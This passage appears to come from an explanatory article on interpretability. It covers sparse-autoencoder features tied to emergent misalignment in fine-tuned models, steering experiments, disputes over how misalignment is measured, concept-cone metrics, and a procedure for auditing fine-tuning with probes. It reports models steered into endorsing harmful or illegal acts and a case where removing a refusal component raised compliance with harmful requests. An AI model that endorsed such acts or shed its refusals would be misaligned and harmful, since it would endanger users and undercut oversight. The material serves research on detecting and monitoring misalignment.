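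"Toxic" fits this evidence well, but "persona" is a stronger claim because it implies a character with consistent traits. Steering with the feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce errors. No single feature produced the same pattern of bad behaviour as any of the misaligned models. One of the top-activating examples is a news report about an award for sexist remarks, which fits the label "offensive quotations" just as well. Some models trained on human-written data also gave misaligned and rather incoherent answers while the feature was barely active, so low activity doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

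A feature's effect can also change with the steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. A small Qwen model normally gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When they amplified the feature strongly, the model gave none, and at a medium strength it sometimes spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead. Wang and colleagues measured misalignment at many strengths, but a misalignment score would not measure a change of character like this one.

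Other work from 2026 questions how researchers measure the misalignment itself. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, regraded the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they trained a Llama model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in response length largely explains why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. It also reports only limited evidence for a stable internal signature of misalignment.

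These problems could explain small differences between models, but they are unlikely to explain how a feature raises the rate to 62%. There is therefore strong evidence that some dictionary features can cause broad misalignment, but weaker evidence that feature 10 represents a character. A more cautious label would be "active on offensive quotations and character-based jailbreaks; makes GPT-4o endorse harmful acts", which is clumsy but implies less about what the feature represents.

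### Two ways of choosing a cone

Both approaches end with a list of directions. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, therefore argue that supervised and unsupervised methods differ "not in kind but in how they select this cone". A concept cone contains everything that can be made by adding up the directions d₁, d₂ and so on in amounts that are never negative:

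cone = all vectors α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + …, where every α is zero or more

In the earlier network, hostility moves an activation by (1, 0) and informality moves it by (1, 1). The cone is the 45° wedge between these two arrows. It contains the point (3, 1), which is two units of hostility plus one of informality, but not (1, 2), which would take two units of informality and minus one of hostility.

Rocchi and colleagues compared the cones of sparse autoencoders with those of concept bottleneck models. These are image classifiers that must base their decisions on scores for concepts chosen in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wing. One measure, coverage, shows how much of the human concept directions the dictionary's cone can rebuild:

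coverage = squared length of the rebuilt directions / squared length of the originals

If a human concept had the direction (1, 2), the closest point in the wedge would be (1.5, 1.5), and the coverage would be 4.5/5 = 0.9, ignoring a sparsity penalty that the researchers add. They also measured predictability, which is how well a linear formula based on the dictionary features estimates the human concepts' scores. A third measure, alignment, is the average strength of the match between each dictionary feature and the human concept that best matches it.

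As a check, they compared trained dictionaries with random ones. These are the results for the image network DINOv2:

| Measure | Everyday images, trained | Everyday images, random | Birds, trained | Birds, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Predictability | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Alignment | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The random dictionaries easily scored best on coverage. In two dimensions, for example, the cone of three arrows spaced 120° apart fills the whole plane, so the arrows cover every possible concept even if none of them points at a concept. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough.

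Their claim is right about the finished lists, since you can't tell from a list of arrows who or what chose them. But a cone leaves out the boundaries between concepts, so two dictionaries with the same cone can divide the same texts into different categories. In the German contract example, the arrow for "German legal text" lies between the arrows for "German" and "legal", so adding it to the dictionary doesn't change the cone.

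Coverage also compares two different kinds of direction, since a bottleneck model's directions detect concepts while a dictionary's vectors rebuild activations. In the hostility network, the proper detector for hostility is (1, −1), which lies outside the wedge. The closest point in the wedge is (1, 0), so coverage is only 0.5, even though the dictionary contains exactly the two directions the network uses.

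### Human concepts as the yardstick

Rocchi and colleagues treat the human concepts as a partial reference. A good dictionary should contain them and may contain much else. They acknowledge that any human list is biased and incomplete. Predictability suits this approach because extra features don't count against a dictionary.

Alignment does count such features against a dictionary, because it averages over all the dictionary's features, and a feature for something nobody has labelled will usually match the list poorly. If researchers had measured the GPT-4o dictionary's alignment with a list that included "evil" but nothing like sarcasm, the sarcasm features would probably have lowered its score. As with the fish photographs, human concepts can show whether a dictionary has missed something familiar, but they are a poor basis for choosing between dictionaries.

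### A procedure that uses both

Suppose a company wants to know whether fine-tuning has changed its model in ways it didn't intend. It could combine the approaches like this:

1. Train a comparison copy of the model on good examples about the same subject, with answers of similar length. This helps to separate harmful changes from the ordinary effects of training.

2. List the traits that would be most worrying, such as "evil" or "dishonest", and compute a contrastive direction for each. Measure how much further the fine-tuned model has moved along these directions than the comparison copy.

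3. Rank the dictionary features by how much they differ between the two copies, using everyday prompts as well as suspicious ones. Keep the labels hidden. Steer with the top features and with random ones at several strengths, and have people read the answers, since a grader looking for "evil" could miss something else.

4. Use the dictionary to correct the words by splitting each contrastive direction into features and looking for any that don't belong. Hiramatsu and colleagues did this with an "unsafe" direction computed from harmful and harmless responses, and found that it contained components for refusing requests. At one layer of a Qwen model, steering with the original direction gave a score of 0.057 on a test of compliance with harmful requests. With a refusal component removed, the score was 0.352. The gains in three other settings were much smaller.

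5. Use human judgements to correct the dictionary. Sort the model's answers into good and bad, compute the contrastive direction between them, and subtract the part that the chosen features account for. If steering with the remainder still produces bad answers, the dictionary has missed something. Train another one on text that resembles those answers.

6. Name the features last, and test each name against a rival on new text. If feature 10 is a "toxic persona", it should be active when a villain chats politely about the weather. If it responds to "offensive quotations", it should be active when a newspaper reports an insult. Use the name that survives to collect examples for a probe, which can monitor the model cheaply. Repeat the third step after every round of training to look for new problems.
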